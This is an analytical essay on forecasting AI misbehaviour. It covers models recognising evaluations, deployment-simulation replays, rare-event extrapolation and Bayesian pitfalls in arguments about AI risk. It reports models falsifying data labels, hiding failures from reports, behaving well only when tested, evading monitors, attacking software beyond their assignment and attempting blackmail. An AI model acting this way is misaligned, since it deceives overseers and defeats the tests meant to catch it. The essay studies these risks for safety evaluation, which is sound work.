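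Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for strategic deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra also voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at a higher one. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

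Evaluators can adjust for a model's awareness of being tested by looking only at the runs where it voiced no suspicion. When OpenAI did this with a set of simulated coding tasks, Astra still drew about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer across all the tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that a model can represent being tested without saying so, and the remaining tasks may differ from the excluded ones in other ways.

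Suppressing the model's representation of being tested would be a more direct check. Researchers would find a direction for this representation, as in the steering experiments on Opus 4.6, and run each task three times: normally, with the direction removed, and with a random change of the same size. Suppose our model hides failures in 2.3 percent of tasks normally and after the random change, but in 5 percent with the direction removed. Then awareness of being tested was probably holding the rate down, and 5 percent is the better forecast.

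If removing the direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, being in a test may not affect that behaviour, or the model may carry the same information elsewhere in its activations. If misbehaviour rises, the direction may have overlapped with a more general representation of caution, and removing that would cause misbehaviour that wouldn't occur in normal use. The experiments on Opus 4.6 measured how often texts about its activations mentioned a test, but a forecaster needs to know how much the model's behaviour changes.

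### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also make tests more like real use by building them from real conversations. In what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, a new model takes over conversations that people have had with older models, and a monitor checks what it does. Situations then come up about as often as they do in real use, and the prompts contain few cues that the model is being tested.

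To test the method, OpenAI recorded advance forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the results for behaviours whose rates in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts, which was barely better than chance. This is a good result, and forecasts of AI misbehaviour are rarely tested this way, but predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting its size.

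The method works less well for agents, because an agent's next action depends on files, services and networks that may have changed since the original conversation. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks, using another model to simulate the software tools' responses. When shown the original and simulated versions of the same task, a judge picked the simulated one as real 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would be chance. Astra's output still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic.

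The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, or 0.063 percent, and Sol in 73. It relied on the chain of thought, so Astra's lower monitorability may explain some of the difference. OpenAI treats the result more as a signal about risk inside the company than as a measure of risk among its customers. Customers also tend to give a better model harder tasks, and replaying old conversations can't account for that change.

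### From a measured rate to rare events

The monitor's highest severity level is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. It flagged neither model at that level in the 54,218 replays.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p is greater than about 3/n. With no cases in 54,218 tasks, we can therefore rule out rates above about one in 18,000, provided the monitor catches every case and the tasks represent those we want to forecast. A rate just under that limit would still mean about 550 cases in ten million tasks. To say that the number is much smaller, we need a further assumption about how rare events relate to common ones.

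*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) bases its forecasts on each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it will show a given behaviour. This chance can be far too small to notice by sampling, but researchers can calculate it for a specific response by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. Wu and Hilton had earlier forecast the probability of one particular token on artificial prompts. The 2025 paper forecasts broader classes of behaviour using the extreme quantiles of the elicitation probabilities, which are the values for the few prompts most likely to produce the behaviour.

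The idea is easiest to see with an invented example. Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 10,000 prompts and finds this pattern:

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | at least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | at least 1 in 10,000 |

Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the elicitation probability rises tenfold. If this continues, one prompt in a million will have an elicitation probability of at least 1 percent. About 100 of these would appear among 100 million prompts, so the developer should expect the behaviour to occur at least once. If the developer had sampled one response to each of the original 10,000 prompts, it would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

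The forecast depends on the pattern continuing well beyond the data, which is plausible if the rare cases are more extreme versions of the common ones. The forecast would fail for a model that behaves well until it sees a secret trigger phrase, because ordinary prompts would give no sign of the trigger. It could also fail if users search for harmful prompts, although the paper cites work from 2024 in which the share of a benchmark's examples that got past a model's safeguards grew predictably with the number of attempts. Forecasting is even harder for agents, because an agent's "prompt" includes everything it has read during its work, and it is hard to know in advance what a representative sample of that would look like.

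### Arguing from theory

Neither kind of extrapolation helps much with systems that nobody has built yet. Forecasts about these systems often start from theory, particularly the argument that most goals give a system a reason to seek resources. Money and computing power are useful for both proving theorems and selling insurance, so a system with either goal has some reason to acquire them. It also has some reason to avoid being shut down before it has finished.

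This argument can work without any knowledge of the system's particular goal. But a reason to seek resources supports a forecast that the system will seize them only if several other things are true. The system must have a goal in the sense discussed earlier, and having more resources than it already has must help it achieve that goal. The system must notice this, and it must expect to gain more than it would lose, which depends on its chance of getting caught and on whether it also cares about staying within its authority. Also, "most goals" means most possible goals, and developers don't choose among those at random. They train models to respect limits, with some success.

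Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that a mature AI would subvert its operators depends on two premises. The first is that the expected gain from subversion exceeds the expected loss at high levels of capability, and the second is that training has not given the AI a lasting concern for its limits. Someone who accepts that resources are useful for most goals can still reject the forecast by disputing either premise.

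Astra's simulated attacks fit the theory, as the model tried to take control of software outside its assignment to help with its task. They also fit OpenAI's more modest explanation that misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from overeagerness to finish a task combined with too permissive a reading of the instructions. If that is right, clearer instructions should help a lot, as they did in AISI's test. A model with a strong goal of its own might instead look for a way around the instructions.

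### What past choices determine

Forecasts can also combine theory with observation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an AI's past choices would predict its choices in a new environment, given generous assumptions about its rationality. They assume that the AI has a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and always picks the action with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where we have observed it. Finally, they assume that we know what the AI is trying to maximise and have plenty of data on the results of every action.

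One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can observe a patient's type.

| Patient type | Good blood pressure | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. If we then use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure, nothing changes for types 1 and 4. The AI's choice depends on what it predicts would happen to types 2, 3 and 5 if their blood pressure were good, and the data contain no patients of those types with good blood pressure.

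Here are two world models that it might have:

- In the first, treatment 1 would now work for types 3 and 5, and treatment 0 for none of the three. Treatment 1 works for four types out of five overall and treatment 0 for one, so the AI keeps prescribing treatment 1.
- In the second, treatment 0 would now work for all three and treatment 1 for none. Treatment 0 works for four types out of five and treatment 1 for two, so the AI switches to treatment 0.

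Both models fit every choice and result we have observed, so collecting more data from the original setting would never show which one the AI has.

Past choices still narrow the range of what the AI could believe. At worst, treatment 1 fails for all three uncertain types and treatment 0 works for all of them, which gives success rates of 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. At best, the reverse is true, and the rates are 1 and 0.2. The AI must therefore believe that the advantage of treatment 1 is between −0.4 and +0.8. Without any data, the range would have been −1 to +1. The narrower range still includes positive and negative values, so we can't rule out either choice here.

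Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this comparison. Let z be the condition that the new setting imposes on everyone (here, good blood pressure). In the simplest case, where the AI has no other information about the patient, we can rule out an action d* exactly when some other action d satisfies

P_d(success and z) > P_d*(success and z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

where each probability is the one we observed when the AI took that action. The left-hand side is the worst case for d, and the right-hand side is the best case for d*. Whenever no action satisfies the inequality, there are world models that fit all the data but disagree about whether d* is worth choosing.

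The last two terms, 1 − P_d*(z), are the share of cases that the new setting makes unfamiliar. Suppose 90 percent of patients had good blood pressure to begin with. Patients who had good blood pressure and for whom treatment 1 works make up 70 percent of all patients, compared with 40 percent for treatment 0. In the new setting, treatment 1 then works for at least 70 percent of patients and treatment 0 for at most 50 percent, so we can be sure the AI won't choose treatment 0. The theorem therefore supports firm forecasts, provided the new setting is mostly familiar and the AI's preference in familiar cases is strong.

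Language models are harder to predict than this AI because they don't reliably choose the action they judge best, nobody knows exactly what they are trying to maximise, and developers don't know in advance how use will differ from testing. Each of these widens the range of possible behaviour. But the theorem allows for any world model that fits the data, however contrived. A pharmacologist could probably dismiss one of the two models above, and evidence from inside the AI might show which one it has. Bellot and colleagues see their results as support for work on designing and inferring world models. They also show that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how fair or harmful an AI believes its decisions to be.

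### Different models with the same test results

Bellot and colleagues assume that we know the AI's goals, but Santos-Grueiro does not. He treats a model's alignment as a hypothesis about how it behaves in every possible interaction, whether that behaviour comes from goals, preferences or rules. Passing a test narrows these hypotheses to what he calls an indistinguishability set, whose members all predict the same distribution of test results. Because of evaluation awareness (see the first section), that set may include both the hypothesis that the model behaves well everywhere and the hypothesis that it behaves well only when tested.

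This conclusion is hard to dispute under its assumptions, but how well it applies to real models depends on how closely they satisfy those assumptions. Santos-Grueiro counts a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything correlated with testing, however weakly. But a badly behaved model can produce exactly the same results as a good one only if it recognises every test in which it would otherwise misbehave.

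Suppose a model recognises 95 percent of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 20 percent of the rest. It will misbehave in 1 percent of test runs, so its chance of completing 500 independent runs without misbehaving is about 0.7 percent. A model that never misbehaves is roughly 150 times as likely to produce a clean record, so a clean record is strong evidence for that model over the first. If the first model instead recognises 99.9 percent of tests, its chance of a clean record is about 90 percent, and the same 500 runs provide almost no evidence. These figures assume the runs are independent. If all 500 contain the same clue that they are tests, a model that recognises one will probably recognise them all.

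The result therefore applies less well to current models, as far as anyone can measure, than to a model that recognises tests almost perfectly. Astra voiced suspicion in at most about half of Apollo's samples, although it may have recognised more tests than it mentioned. The trend is unfavourable, since Astra voiced awareness in 41.1 percent of samples, up from 27.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting.

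Two hypotheses that predict the same test results can still differ greatly in probability, and a forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose the auditors have reasons from outside the tests to give a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. They expect such a model to hide failures in 20 percent of real tasks, and an honest one to do so by accident in 0.1 percent. Their forecast is

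0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

Nearly all of the 1.1 percent comes from the less likely hypothesis. If the model recognises tests perfectly, a thousand more tests would not change that part of the forecast. The auditors could change it by learning more about how the model was trained, or by finding a reading that differs between the two kinds of model.

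## Why a predicted outcome is not a further piece of evidence

Suppose the auditors forecast that a model may well hide serious failures from customers, and they send the forecast to a colleague. She reasons that such a model probably wants to hide them, so the auditors should be more suspicious of it than they were. Her mistake is to treat the forecast as a new finding, when the auditors calculated it from what they already knew.

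A simpler version of the audit shows what goes wrong. The auditors again start with a 10 percent probability of S, the claim that the model has a standing goal of hiding its failures. This time they have no probe, but they notice that the model left a failing test out of a report. Call this observation E, and suppose that 90 percent of models with the goal would do this during an audit, along with 30 percent of models without it, which may only be trying to keep the report short. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, and the probability of S rises to 25 percent. As before, half of the models with the goal and 5 percent of the rest have a serious hidden failure in the first month. The forecast is therefore

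0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5% ≈ 16%

compared with 9.5 percent before the auditors saw the report.

Models with a 16 percent forecast are more likely to have the goal than models in general. Someone who heard only the forecast, and knew how the auditors had calculated it, could work back to 25 percent. The colleague starts from 25 percent, which already includes the missing test, and mistakenly multiplies the odds by 3 again because of the forecast, which would give 50 percent.

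Counting models shows why a forecast adds no evidence. Among 1,000 models, 100 have the goal, and 90 of those leave out a test. Another 270 leave one out but don't have the goal, so 90 of the 360 models that leave out a test have it, or 25 percent. If the auditors calculate a forecast for each of the 360, they get 16 percent for all of them, because the calculation uses nothing that differs between them. Selecting the models with that forecast therefore leaves the same 360. To reach 50 percent, the auditors would need a new observation that excluded most of the 270, such as a second, independent test that flagged 81 of the 90 and only 81 of the 270.

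More generally, let F be a forecast that somebody computed from E and from assumptions they already held. By Bayes' rule,

P(S | E, F) = P(S | E) × P(F | S, E) / P(F | E) = P(S | E)

Given E, the calculation gives the same result whether or not S is true, so both probabilities in the fraction are 1. Philosophers say that E screens off F, meaning that once we know E, learning F gives us no further evidence about S. This holds however long the reasoning from E to F is and however bad the predicted outcome is.

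Few people multiply by 3 twice on purpose, but the mistake is easier to make when the forecast is told as a story, in which the model takes over a company's accounts, conceals a loss and hides the evidence as investigators get closer to finding it. The story may help a listener notice consequences they had overlooked, but the only evidence in it about the model's present goals is still the missing test. Developers can make the same mistake in the opposite direction, by predicting a trouble-free year from a clean audit and then citing that prediction as a further reason to trust the model.

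People don't see every consequence of what they believe, so working out a forecast can rightly change their minds if it exposes a mistake. The auditors' figures imply that 9.5 percent of all models have a serious hidden failure in the first month. If they know the real share is below 1 percent, at least one of their assumptions is wrong. But the evidence that corrects them is the record of past models, which they already had and had failed to use.

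### Forecasts that do count as evidence

The argument assumes that whoever hears a forecast already has all the information behind it. This is often false of other people's forecasts, which are a kind of testimony. Suppose an outside forecaster has studied training data that the auditors haven't seen, and she warns them about the model. Among earlier models that had left out a failing test, she warned about 60 percent of those that turned out to have the goal and 15 percent of the others. Her warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the auditors' probability that the model has the goal from 25 percent to 57 percent. Her record has to come from models that also left out a failing test, because the auditors need to know how much her warning adds to that evidence. If she had read only the auditors' own notes, and were no better than they are at interpreting them, her warning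 would add nothing.

Testimony from many people is easy to overcount. A reply to *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post about how beliefs should change, gives the example of an outsider who hears one person after another say they now believe some technical claim. Each announcement should move the outsider a little, but the total can overshoot if everyone relied on the same evidence. Suppose ten researchers have all read one paper, which deserves a likelihood ratio of 2. An outsider who applies a factor of 2 for each announcement will go from 10 percent to over 99. The right answer is about 18 percent, or slightly more because ten readers had a chance to find a flaw in the paper. An outsider who has overcounted in this way should undo some of the earlier updates.

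At the end of the month, a serious hidden failure would raise the auditors' estimate from 25 percent to 77 percent, and a month without one would lower it to 15 percent. The outcome also tests the theory behind the forecast. For example, when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, its success counted against whatever assumptions lay behind AISI's contrary prediction. Writing a forecast down in advance stops people from deciding afterwards that their theory had implied the result, but it doesn't change the result's likelihood ratio.

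The philosopher Timothy Williamson says in *Probability and Danger* (2009) that a person's evidence is simply what they know, so a fact about the future can already be evidence. If the auditors know that the developer will retire the model in December, that fact is part of their evidence, just as last week's test results are. They don't know that the model will have a serious hidden failure, because they give it a probability of only 16 percent. In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) offer a probabilistic account of inductive knowledge, including knowledge of the future, which implies that people believe only highly probable propositions. On an account like this, a merely likely outcome is not probable enough to be known.

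Feeling certain about a prediction doesn't make it evidence either. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson rejects theories on which people's evidence consists of whatever they are certain of or take for granted, because a sufficiently consistent and blinkered Holocaust denier could do very well by that standard. Someone completely convinced that AI will kill everyone, or that it won't, has not gained evidence by being convinced.

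A harder case is a future fact that people know only by inference from what they have already seen. Suppose the auditors' observations make it 99 percent likely that the model will fail a certain test tomorrow, and that this is enough for them to know it will. Treating tomorrow's failure as evidence then looks a lot like counting the same observations twice. Jeffrey Dunn has argued that Bayesian epistemology does not allow evidence gained by inductive inference, and that Williamson's account is inconsistent because it allows such evidence while sharing the relevant Bayesian features. Williamson replies in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence* that his account can answer this challenge without being changed. Zardini (2017), in *K ⊈ E*, argues on other grounds that knowing something doesn't make it part of one's evidence.

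The auditors don't need to settle this dispute, because it makes very little difference to their numbers. For any outcome O,

P(S | O) = P(S and O) / P(O) ≤ P(S) / P(O)

If O already has a probability of 99 percent, treating it as certain can multiply the probability of S by at most 1/0.99, which would raise a probability of 25 percent to 25.3 percent. So although facts about the future can be evidence on Williamson's view, those that auditors could infer with near certainty add almost nothing.

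### Why today's probability should include tomorrow's evidence

The auditors' 25 percent already allows for both ways the month could end. They will be at 77 percent if a serious hidden failure turns up and at 15 percent if it doesn't, and

0.16 × 77% + 0.84 × 15% ≈ 25%

This is true of any observation. If S is true, it is true either together with O or without it, so

P(S) = P(S and O) + P(S and not O) = P(O) × P(S | O) + P(not O) × P(S | not O)

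The last expression is the average of the probabilities the auditors might later assign, each weighted by how likely they are to assign it. Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches. If a woman ran away after someone denounced her, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. They raised their probability of guilt whatever she did, which the rule forbids because an average can't be lower than all of the numbers in it. Accusers of AI systems can make the same mistake by saying that a model that misbehaves under test has bad goals and that a model that behaves well is hiding them. One can consistently think that good behaviour is only weak evidence of good goals, but anyone who thinks it makes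 bad goals more likely must also think that bad behaviour would make them less likely.

The rule fixes the average of the possible changes, and people can often predict the direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an example in 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical. Imagine someone who is 80 percent confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Their probability today should be

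0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

They can be 80 percent confident that they will become more worried. They still shouldn't move to 50 percent in advance, because the 80 percent chance of a rise of 8 points is balanced by a 20 percent chance of a fall of 32 points.

Carlsmith worries about people who make the opposite mistake and leave the expected observation out. Systems that don't exist yet seem unreal, so someone might guess that even a scary-smart GPT-6 would bring their probability of catastrophe only to 20 percent, which gives 18 percent overall. Then they meet the real thing and jump to 50. Carlsmith shows the inconsistency with a bet. Suppose this person agrees that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them by then, so the deal looks profitable. When the time comes, they think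 it is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30.

Anyone who became much more worried after using GPT-6 Astra, even though it was about as capable as they had expected, should have been more worried beforehand. Someone who became more worried because of the attack on Hugging Face may have a better excuse, if they hadn't thought such an attack was likely.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5 percent probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent probability that the relevant advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together these implied about a 92 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if people built such systems. When he imagined facing systems that outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to feel much less safe than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate. An expected reaction is a reason to change an estimate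 now only if the later judgement is likely to be better. A person with a phobia of flying may know that a crash will seem far more probable once she is on the plane, but this gives her no reason to raise her estimate beforehand.

The rule also limits how likely you should think a large increase in your probability is. Suppose there is a probability q that your probability for a claim S will one day be at least k times its current value, P(S). Those cases contribute at least q × k × P(S) to the average of your possible future probabilities. Since that average is P(S), q can be at most 1/k. The chance you give to your probability doubling should therefore be at most 50 percent, and the chance you give to it increasing tenfold at most 10 percent.

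This severely constrains very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million and later called even that too generous. One percent is 50,000 times higher, so someone who accepts Thorstad's figure must think there is at most one chance in 50,000 that they will ever find the risk that high. Some sceptics say they will take the risk seriously once a leading scientific journal has published the case for it. If they think there is a 10 percent chance of such a paper, and the paper would raise their estimate to 1 percent, their estimate should already be at least 0.1 percent. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99 percent should think there is no more than a 1 percent chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99 percent.

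But people have rarely worked out what they expect to believe later. Carlsmith imagines asking someone how likely it is that the next president will be a potato. They may say one in 10⁵⁰ and then, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule this should almost never happen, but it shows only that people have no precise probability in mind for such an event. He also warns against holding a new estimate down to keep it consistent with a careless old one, since it is better to admit the old estimate was wrong if it was.

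A person's worry about AI can reasonably grow a little every year. People in this position are sometimes told to skip the small increases and move straight to where the trend is leading. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* explains why this may be bad advice. Suppose, to put invented numbers on its example, that there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will work out how to align AI (make it reliably pursue what people intend) at some random point in the next ten years, and that there will be a catastrophe if nobody does. Each year without a solution leaves less time to find one, so the probability of catastrophe rises to 67 percent after five years and 91 percent after nine. Throughout those years, a discovery could still reduce it to zero.

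People who disagree can each expect new evidence to favour their own side. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* describes two rival hypotheses that each start at 50 percent probability. On average, the data will raise the first hypothesis to 60 percent if it is true and lower it to 40 percent if the second is true. A neutral observer therefore expects no change on average, while a convinced supporter of either hypothesis expects the neutral observer to move towards their view. The economics paper *Information Validates the Prior* proves more generally that, under certain conditions, if Anne and Bob start from different estimates, Anne expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer to hers.

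For example, suppose Anne gives S a probability of 80 percent and Bob gives it 20 percent, and they are about to find out whether the model left out a failing test. Bob's probability will rise to 43 percent if it did and fall to 3 percent if it didn't. Weighted by how likely he thinks each result is, these average 20 percent. But Anne thinks the model probably did leave out a test, so she expects Bob's probability to average 34 percent. In the same way, people who worry about AI may be reasoning correctly from their own beliefs when they predict that sceptics will change their minds once they see more capable systems, and so may the sceptics who expect the worriers to calm down. Neither prediction gives a third person any reason to change their mind.

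### Treating "not yet observed" as "improbable"

If it is a mistake to count an outcome as evidence because somebody has predicted it, it is also a mistake to think an outcome improbable because nobody has seen it yet. The absence of an observation is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the claim made the observation likely by now. Its likelihood ratio is

P(not seen by now if the claim is true) / P(not seen by now if the claim is false)

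Suppose we give a claim a probability of 25 percent and look for a sign that can appear only if the claim is true. Not finding the sign can lower that probability only slightly or bring it close to zero.

| Chance of having seen the sign by now, if the claim is true | Likelihood ratio of not having seen it | New probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 24.8% |

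The left-hand column depends on how hard people have looked as well as on what is claimed. If nobody has read the logs, a lack of known hidden failures belongs in the bottom row.

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that people catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone. If so, the lack of such plots belongs in the top row. But the theory is about AIs that have become more powerful than humans, and an AI that would certainly lose has little reason to try. On that reading, the lack of plots belongs near the bottom. The best answer is probably somewhere in between, since a weak AI with alien preferences might well reveal them by mistake.

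Barnett and colleagues also say that hypotheses about hidden malice are implausible because we have no specific evidence for them. Without evidence either way, a hypothesis keeps its prior probability, so this conclusion follows only if the prior was low. Similarly, a reader who finds a book's argument for catastrophe unconvincing should usually remain as worried as they were before reading it. They should become less worried only if they would have expected a better argument had the conclusion been true.

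Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, attacks the inference from "not yet" to "never" with a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme. The scheme's spokesman points out that everyone who has withdrawn their money got back 144 percent of it after two years. He calls this an empirical finding and says that doubts about the next investors rest on theories about the founder's unobservable motives. His opponent replies that the founder's honesty is just as unobservable, and that the payments so far could be explained by either an honest founder or a scheming one. Predicting that payments will continue also requires a theory connecting the past to the future, even if the theory is only that things will go on as they are.

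Yudkowsky accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes right. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century and know of no smaller parts that might change it, so they should expect the same result next year. He objects to relying on extrapolation alone when people know other relevant things, such as how hard it is to earn 20 percent every year.

This analogy, like Barnett and colleagues' analogy of the homemade cookies, is persuasive because of its prior. We distrust the fund because many schemes that promised steady high returns have collapsed. Nobody has a comparable record for very capable AIs, so each analogy relies on a prior from elsewhere that suits its conclusion. Yudkowsky's point about honesty still holds, because the claim that today's models have good intentions is also an inference.

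### Theories that agree until late

Some theories of AI risk make nearly the same predictions about the next few years as their rivals do. Suppose that under one theory AIs will stay well behaved as they become more capable, and under another they will behave well only until they are strong enough to win a conflict with people. If both theories imply a 95 percent chance that the next model's first month will be acceptable, the outcome of that month favours neither theory. If the more pessimistic theory implies a 90 percent chance instead, an acceptable month favours the optimistic theory by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Twenty acceptable months, each with a different model, would favour it by a factor of about 3, and by less if all the models were trained with the same methods.

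Barnett and colleagues regard this as a serious fault in the pessimistic theory. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligent AIs but no testable ones about earlier systems. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, but have consistently said afterwards that their theories were compatible with the new evidence.

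Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a reply to the first charge. Suppose you think a coin is fair and I think it always lands heads. One toss has a 50 percent chance of refuting me and no chance of refuting you, but that is no reason to believe coins found in the street always land heads. He also imagines someone running blindly towards a cliff. We may be unable to say whether they will have fallen after five seconds, but this uncertainty doesn't support the bolder theory that they will fly.

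The coin also shows that the complaint is partly right. Each time it lands heads, the odds of my hypothesis against yours double, so ten heads in a row multiply them by 1,024. A theory that allows for almost anything before the end will lose ground to one that correctly predicted what happened. Barnett and colleagues say that models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Someone who had predicted that would have earned credit for it, and would have lost some of that credit when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the good behaviour of weak AIs can't refute either the claim that superintelligent AIs will be friendly or the claim that they won't. Both sides face this difficulty because the outcome is so distant.

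Researchers can also test a theory about the distant future by testing its premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution that training won't reliably produce the preferences developers want, just as nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce creatures who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which holds little of the information in a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is closer to upbringing, and note that children raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral tend to grow up thinking so too. Researchers can investigate the disagreement by training existing models towards one disposition and finding out what else the models learn.

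Anyone who says their theory makes no predictions about present systems can't also cite those systems as evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite such evidence for their theory of "alien drives". If a blackmail attempt in a test raises the probability of that theory, then by conservation of expected evidence a test without one must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. The same rule excludes a position Carlsmith recalls overhearing in 2018, from someone who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort.

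Barnett and colleagues also dispute what the misbehaviour supports, because they find every item on Yudkowsky and Soares's list distinctly human. For example, the list includes the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", a name taken from a human being. The two sides are comparing the theory of alien drives with different rivals. A blackmail attempt may well favour alien drives over the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice, without favouring them over the theory that AIs have drives much like ours. Observations that would distinguish alien drives from human-like ones would be more useful to this debate than more examples of misbehaviour.

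### Warnings that change what happens

A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose the auditors tell the developer about the 16 percent risk, so the developer has a separate program check every report against the test logs. The first month passes without a serious hidden failure, and people start to say the auditors exaggerated.

Because of the check, the month without a failure is almost worthless as evidence. If the check reduces the chance of such a failure to 2 percent for models with the goal and 1 percent for models without it, a month without a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. Without the check, the chances of failure would have been 50 percent and 5 percent. The ratio would then have been 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and the auditors could have become noticeably less suspicious of the model.

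They can avoid some of the confusion by stating the forecast conditionally, as a 16 percent chance of a serious hidden failure if the developer releases the model unchanged. A month with the check in place doesn't test that forecast, so nobody should score it as a miss. Other evidence could help test it, such as failures that the check caught but the model left out of its reports, or the results of a similar model deployed by a company that ignored the same warning. Without such evidence, an auditor reasons like the people who accused Spee's witches if they credit the warning for every month without a serious failure and would also have claimed to be right after a month with one.

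Warnings can also help bring about what they predict. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that writing about frightening AIs will make models that learn from internet text more likely to behave like them. If so, publishing a forecast can make the outcome more likely, but it reveals nothing new about the model that the forecaster studied. If the outcome then occurs, it supports the forecaster's theory less than it otherwise would have, because the publicity could have produced it even if the theory was wrong.

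## How far internal states and behaviour predict each other

The auditors still need a way to get from what they believe about the model's goals to what they expect it to do. As before, S is the claim that the model has a standing goal of hiding its failures, and O is a serious hidden failure in the first month. The two are related by

P(O) = P(O | S) × P(S) + P(O | not S) × P(not S)

This is an average of two forecasts, one for a model that has the goal and one for a model that lacks it, weighted by how probable each kind of model is. Take the case in which only one model in 1,000 has the goal, and a flag from the probe raises the probability of S to 8.7 percent. Suppose 30 percent of models with the goal have a serious hidden failure in the first month, compared with 0.1 percent of models without it. Before the flag, the forecast is

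0.30 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 99.9% ≈ 0.13%

and after the flag it is

0.30 × 8.7% + 0.001 × 91.3% ≈ 2.7%

The flag makes a failure about 21 times as probable, but a flagged model will still probably get through the month without one. Before the flag, models without the goal account for about three quarters of the expected failures because there are so many of them. Even a perfect detector for the goal, used on every model, would warn the auditors of fewer than a quarter of the failures.

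The change in the forecast equals the change in P(S) multiplied by the gap between P(O | S) and P(O | not S). Here that is 8.6 points times 0.299, or about 2.6 points. If failures were equally likely with or without the goal, the gap would be zero, and even certainty about the goal would not change the forecast.

### Evidence for the 30 percent

The probe provided evidence about S, but not about P(O | S), the rate at which models with the goal act on it. The forecast depends heavily on that rate. After the flag, the forecast would be about 0.35 percent if P(O | S) were 3 percent, and 7.9 percent if it were 90 percent.

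One way to estimate P(O | S) is to break it into conditions that must all hold. Suppose the model has an 80 percent chance of a serious failure during the month. If it has one, there is a 75 percent chance that it can hide the failure from users and any automatic checks. If it can, there is a 50 percent chance that it will, since it may also be disposed to follow instructions or protect the user's data. Multiplying the three gives 30 percent.

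The auditors can investigate opportunity, capability and competing goals separately. To estimate opportunity, they can use logs from similar models to see how often serious failures arise. To test capability, they can tell the model to hide its failures and see whether reviewers notice, much as OpenAI's staff pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors. If the model succeeds, it can hide failures when told to, but this is little evidence of whether it wants to. Competing goals are the hardest to test, because the auditors have to build situations in which hiding a failure conflicts with something else the model might care about, such as following an explicit request to list every failure.

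Opportunity can also change without any change in the model. If a customer moves the model from drafting emails to running payroll, P(O | S) may rise abruptly while every reading of its internal states stays the same.

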